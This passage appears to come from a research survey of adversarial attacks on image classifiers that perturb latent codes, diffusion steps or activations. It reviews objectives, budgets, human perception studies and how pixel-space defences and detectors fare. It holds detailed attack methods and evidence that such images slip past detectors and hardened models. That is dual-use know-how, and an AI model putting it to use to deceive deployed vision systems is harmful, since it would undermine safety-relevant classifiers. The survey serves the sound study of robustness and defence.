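3. If the classifier no longer answers "broccoli", the attack goes part of the way back, repeatedly halving the interval until it finds a point where the answer is still "broccoli".
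4. It repeats the last two steps, 1,000 rounds in all.

Every intermediate picture fools the classifier, so the success rate is 100% by construction. The attack varies in how close it can get to the animal.

Perturbing the first intermediate layer turned a bird completely black and made its background uniform. Perturbing the second layer, which Čermák and Adam prefer, changed the texture of a dog's fur and the length of a bird's beak. In the third layer, the changes no longer followed the animal's shape and were close to pixel noise. Čermák and Adam chose the photographs by hand, so the examples show a range of effects but not how often each occurs.

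On handwritten digits, attacks through the decoder produced images further from the original than a standard pixel attack did. Against an ordinary classifier, the average ℓ2 distance from the original was 15.28 with the decoder and 7.85 for the pixel attack. Against the hardened classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which already resists small pixel changes, the distances were 22.78 and 17.36, a proportionally smaller difference.

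The decoder also makes the attack harder to detect from the last bit of each eight-bit pixel value. When we keep only that bit, the pixel attack on the ordinary classifier leaves a visible disturbance, while the decoder attack preserves the original image's pattern. But the pixel attack also preserves the pattern when it targets the hardened classifier.

### An attack through the Stable Diffusion autoencoder

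Generative models have improved greatly since these experiments. Shaar and colleagues use the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without training anything. Their Latent Transfer Attack searches for a latent code whose decoded image fools a source classifier, then uses that image to attack other classifiers.

1. The encoder turns a 256 × 256 photograph into a code z of 4,096 numbers.
2. The decoder turns z into an image, and the attack makes four random variants of it. Each has a different size, between 224 and 288 pixels, and a slightly different crop.
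3. The attack averages the source classifier's loss over the four variants and subtracts a penalty for large pixel changes.
4. Adam adjusts z to increase the result.
5. After every tenth step, the attack blurs the change it has made to the code.

It then returns to the second step, for 150 steps in total. The random variants are necessary because the decoder's images are larger than most classifiers expect, and a perturbation that works only with one way of resizing and cropping would transfer badly. With t for a random variant and n for the number of pixel values, the objective is

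$$\max_z\;\; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[L_M\big(t(f^{-1}(z)),y\big)\Big]\;-\;\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;|f^{-1}(z)_i-x_i|-\varepsilon\big)$$

with ε = 16/255 and λ = 10. The penalty is zero as long as every pixel value stays within ε of the original and grows with the average excess. Shaar and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict limit because an image that has been clipped and encoded again would not return to the same latent code. The perturbation function simply adds numbers to the code and has no limit of its own, so only the penalty keeps the attack near the original photograph.

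The blurring acts on neighbouring positions in the 32 × 32 grid of the code, each of which corresponds to a block of 8 × 8 pixels. With the weights used, each pass leaves a uniform change as it is and shrinks a checkerboard pattern to about a third of its strength. This removes local artefacts and favours broad, smooth changes.

They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with nine classifiers, including the source. The table gives their reported average success rate and the average over the eight classifiers excluding the source, calculated from their results.

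| Source classifier | Reported average | Without the source | Reported average of the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 88.7% | 83.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 79.3% |

The latent attack's advantage is mostly against vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and compare them. With ResNet-50 as the source model, the latent attack succeeded on an average of 86.5% of images against the four transformer-type classifiers, compared with 72.8% for the best rival attack. But P2FA, a recent pixel-space attack, did better than the latent attack against each of the four other convolutional networks, which are more similar to ResNet-50.

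The autoencoder's errors explain little of this success, since unperturbed copies had an average success rate of only 10.2%. Some of that 10.2% is probably ordinary misclassification. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that ten classifiers, including several of the same ones, misclassified 6.8% of a similar set of photographs without any attack.

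Shaar and colleagues also tried five defences. These are the results with ResNet-50 as the source:

| Defence | What it does | Latent attack | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | trains the classifier on attacked images | 57.6% | 46.5% |
| HGD | removes noise, guided by the classifier's features | 91.3% | 77.4% |
| NRP | restores the features of a clean image | 77.3% | 57.7% |
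| Randomized smoothing | classifies many noisy copies and combines the answers | 64.1% | 40.6% |
| DiffPure | adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model | 63.9% | 35.5% |

The average over the five is 70.8%, rising to 74.0% with ResNet-152 and 87.5% with VGG-16. Some of these successes may again be ordinary errors, because defences often reduce accuracy on clean images. For example, all seven competing attacks scored between 40.9% and 46.5% against the adversarially trained models, although their strength varied widely elsewhere. The differences between attacks are therefore more informative than the percentages.

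The attack is slow, taking 38 seconds per image on one graphics processor, compared with 23 seconds for P2FA and half a second for the fastest competing attack.

### Did the attack stay within its budget?

A success rate means little without the size of the change. Shaar and colleagues report image quality as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). If r is the root-mean-square change in a pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

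$$\mathrm{PSNR}=-20\log_{10} r$$

in decibels, so a higher PSNR means a smaller change. If no value changes by more than 16/255, r cannot exceed 16/255 and the PSNR is at least 24.05. An average over such images must also be at least 24.05, but the reported average with ResNet-50 as the source is 22.26.

This comparison is valid only if the PSNR measures the distance from the original photograph rather than from its decoded copy. It must, because the unperturbed copies have a PSNR of 25.98, and comparing a copy with itself would give r = 0 and an infinite PSNR. The attack therefore exceeds its nominal limit on at least some images, and probably on most.

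We can convert the averages into typical changes, measured in brightness steps out of 255. The best competing attack is P2FA for the two ResNets. For VGG-16, it is ILPD, another pixel-space attack.

| Source classifier | Latent attack, PSNR | Latent attack, typical change | Best rival, typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.26 | 19.7 | 11.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.99 | 20.3 | 11.9 |
| VGG-16 | 18.75 | 29.4 | 14.5 |

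All the competing pixel-space attacks have an average PSNR above 24.05, which is consistent with a strict limit of 16/255. The latent attack makes changes about 1.7 to 2 times as large, so the comparison of success rates is uneven. The latent attack has its highest success rate and largest lead with VGG-16, where it also makes by far its largest changes. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 relies on simple features that many networks share, but the size of the changes may explain part of the lead.

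The penalty is too weak to enforce the limit. If the attack lowers the probability of the correct label from 1% to 0.1%, the loss rises by ln 10, or about 2.3. With λ = 10, that increase offsets the penalty for exceeding the limit by 0.23, or 59 brightness steps, in every pixel value. In the paper's tests, changing ε from 4/255 to 32/255 left the success rate between about 89.5% and 89.9%, which would be hard to explain if the limit constrained the attack.

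Their tests of the separate components show the same pattern, again with ResNet-50 as the source:

| Version | Average success | Typical change (brightness steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder only | 10.2% | 12.8 |
| Search over the code | 96.8% | 25.9 |
| Search with the penalty | 96.5% | 24.8 |
| Search with random variants | 98.1% | 27.6 |
| Search with blurring | 82.0% | 18.1 |
| All three additions | 89.9% | 19.7 |

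The blurring reduces the change much more than the penalty does, but it also lowers the attack's success far more. Shaar and colleagues measured the perturbations of 100 images and found that they consist mostly of broad, smooth variations, more so than those of any rival attack. They argue that the attack transfers because different classifiers respond similarly to such variations. But if smoothness alone were responsible, blurring should lower success only slightly. Either the finer details of the perturbation also help, or the total size of the change matters a great deal. A comparison at equal PSNR would help to decide between these explanations.

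Part of the excess is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. An attacker could avoid this error by decoding both the original code and the perturbed code, adding the difference between the two decoded images to the original photograph, and clipping the sum to the ball. This would allow a fair comparison with the pixel attacks, although it would no longer be a pure encode-and-decode attack.

A large pixel change may be hard to see, so Shaar and colleagues also asked eight people to judge whether single images were original or modified, using 50 of each.

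| Images | Judged original |
|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 91.5% |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% |
| GI-FGSM (pixel-space attack) | 19.2% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 19.0% |
| P2FA (pixel-space attack) | 11.5% |

If each person judged every image, there were 400 judgements per row, and the latent attack and GI-FGSM differ by only one. Using a generative decoder did not make the attack hard to notice. The sample is small, as they acknowledge, but the difference between 19.0% and 91.5% is unlikely to be chance.

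DiffAttack, which uses a whole diffusion model rather than only its autoencoder, produced images that people mistook for originals about five times as often as P2FA's, even though its typical pixel change with ResNet-50 as the source was larger (17.4 steps against 11.5). Its attacks succeeded much less often, at an average rate of 51.1% against the nine classifiers. The study did not include images passed through the autoencoder without a perturbation, so it cannot show how much of the visible damage came from the autoencoder itself.

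### Perturbing the denoising steps

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It can produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Stable Diffusion removes noise from latent codes, and its autoencoder turns the final code into pixels. To attack an existing photograph, the attacker needs a noisy code that the model will denoise back into that photograph. The usual method, DDIM inversion, takes a deterministic version of the denoising process and runs it approximately in reverse.

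According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), DiffAttack was the first method to use a diffusion model for adversarial examples. It inverts a clean image into a noisy code, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss through the denoising steps and uses it to change the code. Two other terms act on the model's attention maps, which record how strongly parts of the image relate to each other and to the text prompt. One term draws the prompt's attention away from the correct object, and the other preserves the layout of the picture.

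This fits the three-part definition well. If E and D are the autoencoder's encoder and decoder, Inv is the inversion and Den is the complete denoising process, then

$$f(x)=\mathrm{Inv}(E(x)),\qquad f^{-1}(z)=D(\mathrm{Den}(z)),\qquad a(z)=z+\delta$$

Here δ is a change to the noisy code. The decoder is now a long sequence of network evaluations, and ordinary backpropagation has to store all their intermediate results. *IDATA* (2026) notes that this memory requirement limits how many denoising steps an attacker can use.

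Jiang and colleagues compare two solutions. One skips the denoising steps when computing the gradient and replaces their effect with a constant factor. The other stores only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the rest, which is slower but gives the exact gradient. When attack images generated using ResNet-50 were tested on nine other classifiers, the average success rate was 75.3% with the constant factor and 88.0% with the exact gradient. The exact version also used 10 denoising steps instead of 50, so the gradient may not explain the whole difference.

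The model nearly reproduces the photograph from an unperturbed noisy code, but a small change to the code can produce a noticeably different picture. Jiang and colleagues therefore train a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA, on each photograph before attacking it, so that the model produces a picture similar to the photograph even from a perturbed code. They then keep the noisy code within a ball of radius 0.4 around its starting point. The additional weights alone only slightly raise the classifiers' error rate, from 6.8% on the originals to 7.6% on unperturbed copies.

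This fits the definition less well, because the definition assumes one decoder for all images and the LoRA gives each image its own. We can make it fit by including the LoRA weights in the embedding and having the perturbation function leave them unchanged, but the embedding then contains much more than a description of the image.

A further part of the method is harder to fit. In each of the last ten denoising steps, Jiang and colleagues also push the code in a direction that raises the source classifier's loss. This is called guidance, and it means that the attacker intervenes during decoding as well as before it. To write it in the three-part form, let the encoder add an empty place to the embedding for each of the ten steps. The perturbation function fills the places with the pushes η₁ to η₁₀, and the decoder applies each one at its step:

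$$f(x)=(z,0,\dots,0),\qquad a(f(x))=(z+\delta,\;\eta_1,\dots,\eta_{10})$$

The formula now works, but the decoder condition causes trouble. Encoding the finished image always puts zeros in the ten places, so the decoding error is at least

$$\sqrt{\|\eta_1\|_2^2+\dots+\|\eta_{10}\|_2^2}$$

The condition counts all of the guidance as error, even if the picture is perfect, so the attack can meet it only if the pushes are small. This seems to be a weakness of the condition more than of the attack, because the condition assumes that the finished image reveals everything the attacker did to the embedding.

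A diffusion model can be guided without a classifier's gradient. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) combines a search over latent codes with guidance from the diffusion model itself. The attacker only queries the target classifier for its scores, and one version uses an extra query per step to choose the class that guides the denoising. On a ResNet-50, the latent attack did better than an earlier attack that uses only the classifier's final decision, even when the earlier attack had ten times as many queries.

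Some diffusion attacks start from random noise instead of an existing image. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate a picture of one class, such as a cat. During denoising, it adds a gradient that moves the target classifier's prediction towards a different label. After each complete picture, it uses the classifier's gradient to improve the starting noise, and it repeats the process three times. With ResNet-50 as the source, the success rate was 97.6% on that network and averaged 51.2% on nine others.

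There is no original x to encode here. We could force the method into the formula by using the label "cat" as the embedding, but the attacker would then have the same set of possible pictures for every photograph of a cat. Huang and Tang's method can also use a reference photograph. At each decoding step, it mixes a noisy version of the photograph into the parts of the picture that most influence the classifier. Because the photograph enters repeatedly during decoding, the method still does not encode an image, change the embedding once and decode the result.

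## What bounds a perturbation that is not measured in pixels, and does the image keep its meaning?

Attackers who change embeddings choose their limits case by case. Stutz and colleagues let each latent number change by up to 0.3, Jiang and colleagues keep a noisy code within a radius of 0.4, and the style attack scales channel statistics by up to 1.5. These limits are not directly comparable with each other or with the usual pixel limit of 8/255.

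A single number can bound a pixel perturbation because all pixel values share a scale and a meaning, but the activations in an embedding share neither. Over a set of photographs, one activation may range from 0 to 1,000 and another from 0 to 2, so a change of 1 is trivial for the first and half the range of the second. Dividing each activation by its range puts them on the same scale, but they still have different meanings. One may respond to fur and another to the sharpness of an edge, so changing each by the same share of its range can correspond to very different changes in the picture.

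### Limiting activations by their quantiles

Xu, Tao and Zhang (2020), in *D²B*, looked for a fairer unit for the bound. Unlike the style attack, which all three also worked on, D²B has no decoder. The attacker changes the pixels directly, as in PGD, so there is no reconstruction error. The limit comes from a separate network, the reference model, whose activations at a chosen point must stay close to their values for the original image. In the three-part definition, the encoder and decoder do nothing, and A contains the functions that keep every activation within its limit.

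Their first attempt applied the pixel ball to activations. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each activation over the training images and let the activation change by up to a fixed percentage of that range. If the range is 0 to 1,000 and the current value is 500, a limit of 10% allows values from 400 to 600. They clipped any activation that left its interval, but the resulting images looked unnatural.

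Part of the trouble was the clipping. The attacker controls only the pixels, and clipping an activation in the attacker's copy of the network does not change the image. In the unmodified network, the same image can push that activation far past its limit. Xu, Tao and Zhang tested this on a hardened ResNet-152 with a limit of 1% of the range. None of the images made with clipping stayed within the limit, and the activation that strayed furthest had on average moved 4.3 times as far as allowed. They replaced clipping with a penalty for each activation,

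$$10^5\,\rho^{200},\qquad \rho=\frac{\text{change in the activation}}{\text{change allowed in that direction}}$$

The penalty is 0.00007 at 90% of the allowed change, about 13,000 at 99% and over 700,000 at 101%. With this penalty, 97% of the images stayed within the limit.

The fixed percentage was also a problem, because the same change can matter more at some values of an activation than at others. The final version of D²B therefore measures changes in quantiles. Write h_i(x) for activation i on image x, and C_i(v) for the share of training images on which this activation is at most v. A new image x′ is allowed if

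$$\big|C_i(h_i(x'))-C_i(h_i(x))\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } i$$

This is an ℓ∞ ball again, in coordinates that use each activation's quantile in place of its value.

Suppose an activation follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 moves it from the 50th percentile to the 69th, a shift of 19 percentage points. Raising it from 4 to 4.5 moves it from 99.87% to 99.98%, a shift of 0.11 points. The same change of 0.5 therefore uses about 170 times as much of the allowance near the centre as in the tail.

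With ε = 0.1, an activation at 1 may move between about 0.75 and 1.25. An activation at 4 may fall to 2.27, but it has no upper limit, because a normal distribution reaches its highest quantile only at infinity. If the attacker uses the recorded values instead of a fitted curve, the limit is the highest value in the training set. Xu, Tao and Zhang justify allowing larger changes to high activations by suggesting that the network is probably insensitive to differences among such large values. That need not be true, since large values may be rare simply because the pattern that produces them is rare.

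The limit also has to apply at the right point in the network. A limit on the output of a ReLU layer would not restrict a change from −1 to −50, since the ReLU maps both to zero. D²B therefore limits the values just before the ReLU, at a point that all the data has to pass through.

Xu, Tao and Zhang compared the two kinds of limit by enforcing both with the same penalty and attacking the hardened ResNet-152. The quantile limit gave images closer to the originals at every strength, according to an automatic similarity score. People also preferred its images at the larger strengths. At the smallest strengths they slightly preferred images from the percentage limit, but this may be due to chance.

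The table compares D²B with BIM (PGD without the random start) on the same classifier. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the last column gives the range over three layers.

| Attack | Success rate | ℓ2 distance | Largest pixel change | Largest quantile shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, pixel limit of 4% | 58% | 14.49 | 0.04 | 0.65 to 0.89 |
| D²B, weakest setting | 61% | 6.65 | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
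| D²B, strongest setting | 98% | 27.08 | 0.26 | 0.33 to 0.44 |

A perturbation can be small when measured in pixels but large when measured in activations, or the reverse. At similar success rates, the largest change D²B makes to any pixel is almost three times BIM's, but the largest change BIM makes to any activation is about ten times D²B's.

Users saw pairs of images for 5 seconds and picked the one that looked real. On the hardened classifier, they picked D²B's image 41% of the time, the style attack's 35% and BIM's 30%. With 300 choices per attack, the difference between 41% and 35% could be chance. When the attacks targeted a chosen label on an ordinary ResNet-50, D²B reached 50% and the style attack 36%, which is a clear difference.

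D²B shares the pixel ball's weakness of limiting each number separately. Some images showed checkerboard patterns, probably because neighbouring activations could move independently. Xu, Tao and Zhang largely removed the patterns with another penalty, which pulls each activation's shift towards the average shift of its neighbours.

### A learned distance between images

An attacker can also limit one overall distance between the two images. A widely used distance of this kind is learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS). A trained network processes both images. At every position in several layers, LPIPS rescales the list of channel values to length 1, giving B̂, and compares the two lists:

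$$d(x,x')=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\sum_{c} w_{l,c}\big(\hat B^{\,l}_{h,w,c}(x)-\hat B^{\,l}_{h,w,c}(x')\big)^2$$

Here l is the layer, H_l and W_l are the height and width of its grid, and w is a weight for each channel. People see an image with two distorted versions and choose the one closer to the original. Training adjusts the weights until the distance mostly agrees with their choices. The perturbation set is every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

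The LPIPS weights address the problem of units by giving more weight to channels whose changes people notice. But the features still come from a network that an attacker can fool, so a small LPIPS distance does not guarantee that two images look alike. A large distance does not mean that the label has changed either, since repainting a car changes its appearance but not its label.

### Learning the set from real examples

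Wong and Kolter start from examples of the changes they want to allow, such as the same scene photographed in different light. Each example pairs an image x with a perturbed version x̃. They train a conditional variational autoencoder (a VAE that also receives x) on these pairs.

1. One network reads x alone and predicts a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for each latent number.
2. The encoder reads both x and x̃ and predicts latent numbers that describe the change between them.
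3. The decoder receives these latent numbers together with x and tries to rebuild x̃.
4. Training reduces the error in x̃ and also the KL divergence, which measures how far the encoder's prediction is from the prediction based on x alone.

After training, the attacker no longer needs x̃ and chooses the latent numbers freely within a ball:

$$S(x)=\big\{\, f^{-1}\big(\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u,\;x\big)\;:\;\|u\|_2\le\varepsilon \,\big\}$$

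The radius ε is measured in predicted standard deviations, so each latent coordinate has its own unit, which can vary from image to image. The decoder receives the original image and only has to supply the change, which avoids the blur typical of VAEs. To write this in the three-part form, we can let the embedding consist of x and an empty slot for u. Under the decoder condition, u then counts as an error, as it did with diffusion guidance.

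Wong and Kolter define two properties that a learned set should have. A set has the *necessary subset* property if it contains a close copy of the real perturbed image:

$$\text{there is an } x'\in S(x)\ \text{ with }\ d(x',\tilde x)<\delta_3$$

where d is a distance such as mean squared error. This property matters for attacks, because a set without it leaves out changes that really happen. The *sufficient likelihood* property concerns random choices of u. Each u gives a normal distribution over images, centred on the decoder's output, and the average probability density of the real x̃ must be at least δ₄. A set with this property is useful for generating extra training images at random.

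They prove that a well-trained conditional VAE has both. Let E be an upper limit on the average squared error when the encoder chooses the latent numbers, and let the KL divergence of latent number i be at most K_i/2. Take a radius r that contains a share s of a standard normal distribution. Then there is an image x′ with

$$x'\in S(x)\ \text{ for }\ \varepsilon=Br+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i},\qquad \|x'-\tilde x\|_2^2\le \frac{E}{s}$$

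B is at least 1 and approaches 1 as the K_i approach zero. The error bound holds because, if every point in the part of the distribution with share s had an error above E/s, the average error over the whole distribution would exceed E. The rest of the proof converts the encoder's choice into a distance from μ(x). A companion theorem bounds the average error over random u, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with r and the K_i.

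The theorem assumes that training has succeeded, and it needs a large radius to be useful. The CIFAR-10 model has about 500 latent numbers, and in that many dimensions a ball that contains half of a standard normal distribution has a radius of about 22. Wong and Kolter test their classifiers at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, where s is practically zero and the bound is useless. The better evidence for these radii is empirical. The encoder places real corrupted images at a range of distances, and the three radii are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those distances, so the ball of radius 3.9 covers about half of the images.

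The theorem also doesn't limit how far images in the set can be from real perturbations. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error that is zero except for a spike of height a and width 2/a². With a = 100, the error averages about 0.004 under a standard normal distribution, but an attacker who finds the spike gets an error of 100. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared distance from the real corrupted image is 0.005 for the closest image in the learned set, 0.029 for a random one and 0.17 for the furthest. A large maximum distance isn't always a fault, because a set that includes rotations has to contain images whose pixels differ greatly.

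For CIFAR-10, the training pairs cover twelve corruptions at their most severe level, including blur, fog, snow and heavy compression. The radius has a recognisable meaning here, since a ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur and motion blur but leaves out fog, frost and snow. The table shows accuracy in percent, and its last three columns are for an attacker who searches the learned set.

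| Training | Unaltered | Real corruptions | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| On the real corruptions | 90.6 | 87.7 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| On random images from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial, in the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
| Adversarial, in an ℓ∞ pixel ball | 89.7 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

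The last three columns favour training on the learned set, since the same decoder produces the test images. The column for real corruptions is a more independent test, and both methods that use the learned set score almost three points higher there than training on the corruptions themselves. Adversarial training has no advantage over random sampling on real corruptions and only helps against an attacker.

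The lighting results are more mixed. The data are about a thousand scenes, each in 25 lighting conditions, and the model must label the material at every point of the picture. At the largest radius, 17, adversarial training in the learned set gives 35.4% accuracy, against 27.1% for training on the real photographs. But on real changes in lighting, training on the photographs does better, with 45.2% against 41.7%.

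These tests compare the set with perturbations that actually occurred. The wellness conditions make no such comparison, so an attack can meet them without producing any realistic change. But a set that contains every possible image perfectly satisfies the necessary subset property. Wong and Kolter accept some excess because they think a set that is too large is usually better than one that is too small when testing against attacks, but the excess can include images that no longer show what the original did.

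### When the correct label changes

None of these limits involves the label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* tests whether people still give handwritten digits the same label after changes within an ℓp ball. For each digit, the authors searched for a similar-looking digit of another class, shifted and rotated it to fit, and changed the original towards it within the limit. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the images, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% agreed on a new one.

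| Change allowed (ℓ∞) | Automatic search | Editing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They tested the images on a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On the 100 automatically produced images at this limit, the classifier kept the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited images, agreement fell to 12%. The guarantee is correct, but when a change within the limit alters the digit people see, the guaranteed label is wrong.

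A limit of 0.4 is almost 13 times the usual 8/255, so this does not show that the usual setting is too loose. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255 and showed people the images that fooled it. They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of adversarial images. The study was small, and attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people than attacks on ordinary ones. If the estimate is right, even a classifier as good as a person would score only about 90% on this benchmark.

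A better distance would help, but one that solves the problem completely is hard to find. If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify everything, because the nearest example would always have the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* concludes that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. This applies to LPIPS and quantiles as well as pixel norms. A small enough radius can still preserve a given image's label, but it also excludes many harmless changes.

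A ball in latent space has the same problem, as the earlier example of Stutz and colleagues' single VAE-GAN shows. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) studied it with 364 human assessors in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. They searched the latent spaces of VAEs, diffusion models and GANs, which train a generator against a network that learns to detect generated images. They kept every latent number within the range seen in training, but people still had to check whether each misclassified image was valid, meaning that it belonged to the task, and whether it kept its label. VAEs were good enough for handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more images that passed both checks.

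A larger share of an attack's counted successes can be invalid when the classifier is better. Suppose an attacker produces 1,000 images, and 50 of them are invalid because they now show another class. Even if the classifier labels those 50 correctly, they count as successes because their labels have changed. If it gets 30% of the other 950 wrong, there are 335 successes, and 15% of them are invalid. If a better classifier gets only 1% wrong, there are about 60 successes, and 84% are invalid. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) reports the same pattern in practice, with images that fooled a high-quality system more likely to be invalid. Label checks therefore matter most for hardened classifiers, which researchers use as the most difficult test.

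Another approach is to specify which part of the meaning has to survive. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written requirement, such as that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres in the same lane. A diffusion model then changes details that are irrelevant to the condition, such as the other vehicle's colour. Whether the condition still holds is easier to check than whether the whole image has kept its meaning. The search assumes that each edit leaves the condition true, although Mozumder and colleagues report that the edits did this effectively in their case studies.

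*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) measures label preservation directly, as the share of generated images that people judge to retain their class. It separately reports how often people are unsure and how realistic the images look. Measuring realism separately from label preservation is useful because a cartoon of a dog is clearly a dog but not a realistic photograph.

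### Asking people whether an image looks modified

SCOOTER, the evaluation framework of Fazlija and colleagues, focuses on whether people notice the attack. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as one that has no ℓp limit on its pixels and meets three conditions: people give it the same label as the original, the classifier gets it wrong, and people rate it about as unmodified as real images.

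Participants first take a colour vision test and must identify the modified image in at least five of six pairs. They then rate 50 real photographs, 50 attacked images and six attention checks, one at a time, on the scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real). An attack passes if the data show that the average ratings of real and attacked images differ by at most 0.2. The 0.2 margin is based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between simulated groups of participants.

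The attacks started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs and had to fool a hardened ResNet-50. In all, 346 people completed the study. The first three attacks in the table change colours, and the last three use diffusion models.

| Attack | Participants | Attack success rate | Rating, attacked | Rating, real | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSV | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| Semantic | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
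| NCF | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Every attack failed the test, and even the smallest difference was more than five times the margin. DiffAttack's images were easier to spot than those of the simple HSV attack, even though DiffAttack uses a diffusion model. In Shaar and colleagues' small study, people took 57% of DiffAttack's images for originals. The hardened classifier probably explains much of the contrast between the two studies. AdvPP came closest to passing, but it rarely fooled the classifier. Its difference was smaller partly because it also made people less sure of the real photographs.

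A seventh experiment, with 50 more sets of ratings, tested Liu and colleagues' version of the style attack. The attacker had no access to the hardened classifier, and only 108 of the 2,966 images fooled it. Their average rating was −0.52, against 0.49 for real photographs, so this attack failed too.

Fazlija and colleagues also checked whether automatic measures could replace the participants by comparing the ratings with 15 measures of similarity to the original, including LPIPS. For each attack they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure and the ratings put the images in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The highest correlation was only 0.46 for the HSV attack and between 0.10 and 0.27 for the other five. LPIPS was not the best measure for any of the six. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these measures, because participants judged single images and often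 never saw the original. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, recognised most images from four of the attacks as modified but only 29% of AdvPP's, though newer models may do better.

The study does not test whether images keep their labels, because participants rated how modified an image looked but did not say what it showed. Neither answer can be inferred from the other. A lizard with bright red patches is obviously modified but still a lizard. ACA often produces an entirely new picture that only vaguely resembles the original, with the main object in an abstract form. Some of its 42.8% success rate may therefore come from images whose original label no longer applies. Asking participants to name the object as well would show how many such images there are.

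## Do defences built for pixel perturbations hold, and can a classifier be trained for the wider kind?

By 2020, developers had two main ways to protect a classifier from pixel-space attacks. A detector flags suspicious images and leaves the classifier unchanged, while a hardened classifier has to label attacked images correctly. Xu and colleagues tried the style attack on two detectors and five kinds of hardened classifier, all designed for pixel perturbations.

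### What the detectors caught

"The Odds are Odd", a detector from 2019, adds random noise to an image and measures how the activations just before the classifier's output change. They change differently for PGD examples than for ordinary images. The table gives the share of images the detector flagged.

| Images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (false alarms) | 0.95% | 19.20% |
| PGD | 99.61% | 99.40% |
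| Style attack | 0.04% | 25.30% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged style examples less often than ordinary photographs. One possible reason is that noise easily disturbs the wrong label of a PGD example but hardly affects that of a style example. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence because the detector raised many false alarms there. The detector's developers had published no ImageNet settings, so Xu and colleagues had to find their own.

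Another group had got past this detector in 2019 with an attack designed against it, but the style attack got past it without using any knowledge of the detector.

The other detector, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, compares an image's activations with those of training images. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it caught only 5.42% of style examples and 11.32% of PGD examples. Because it missed most examples of both kinds, we can learn little about the style attack from this result.

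### Accuracy of the hardened classifiers

The table shows the accuracy of the hardened classifiers in percent, with the ImageNet figures from the published version of the paper.

| Hardened classifier | Unaltered | PGD | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training with domain adaptation | 84.84 | 52.84 | 2.56 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' training | 77.84 | 41.43 | 7.05 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.97 | 54.02 | 8.64 |
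| CIFAR-10, PixelDP | 44.3 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, feature denoising, attack towards a chosen label | 61.25 | 42.60 | 11.41 |
| ImageNet, feature denoising, attack towards any wrong label | 61.25 | 12.50 | 1.25 |
| The same, correct if the label is among the top five | 78.12 | 27.15 | 1.25 |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack. PixelDP adds noise inside the network to prove that small pixel changes won't change the prediction. Feature denoising adds layers that smooth the activations.

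The decimals may not be reliable. The ImageNet attacks supposedly used 1,000 images, but 1.25% of 1,000 is 12.5, so the actual number must have been different. The accuracy of the classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' method is also well below the 87.3% they reported on unaltered images, so it is probably a smaller network. Neither point changes the main result that every classifier in the table did much worse against the style attack than against PGD.

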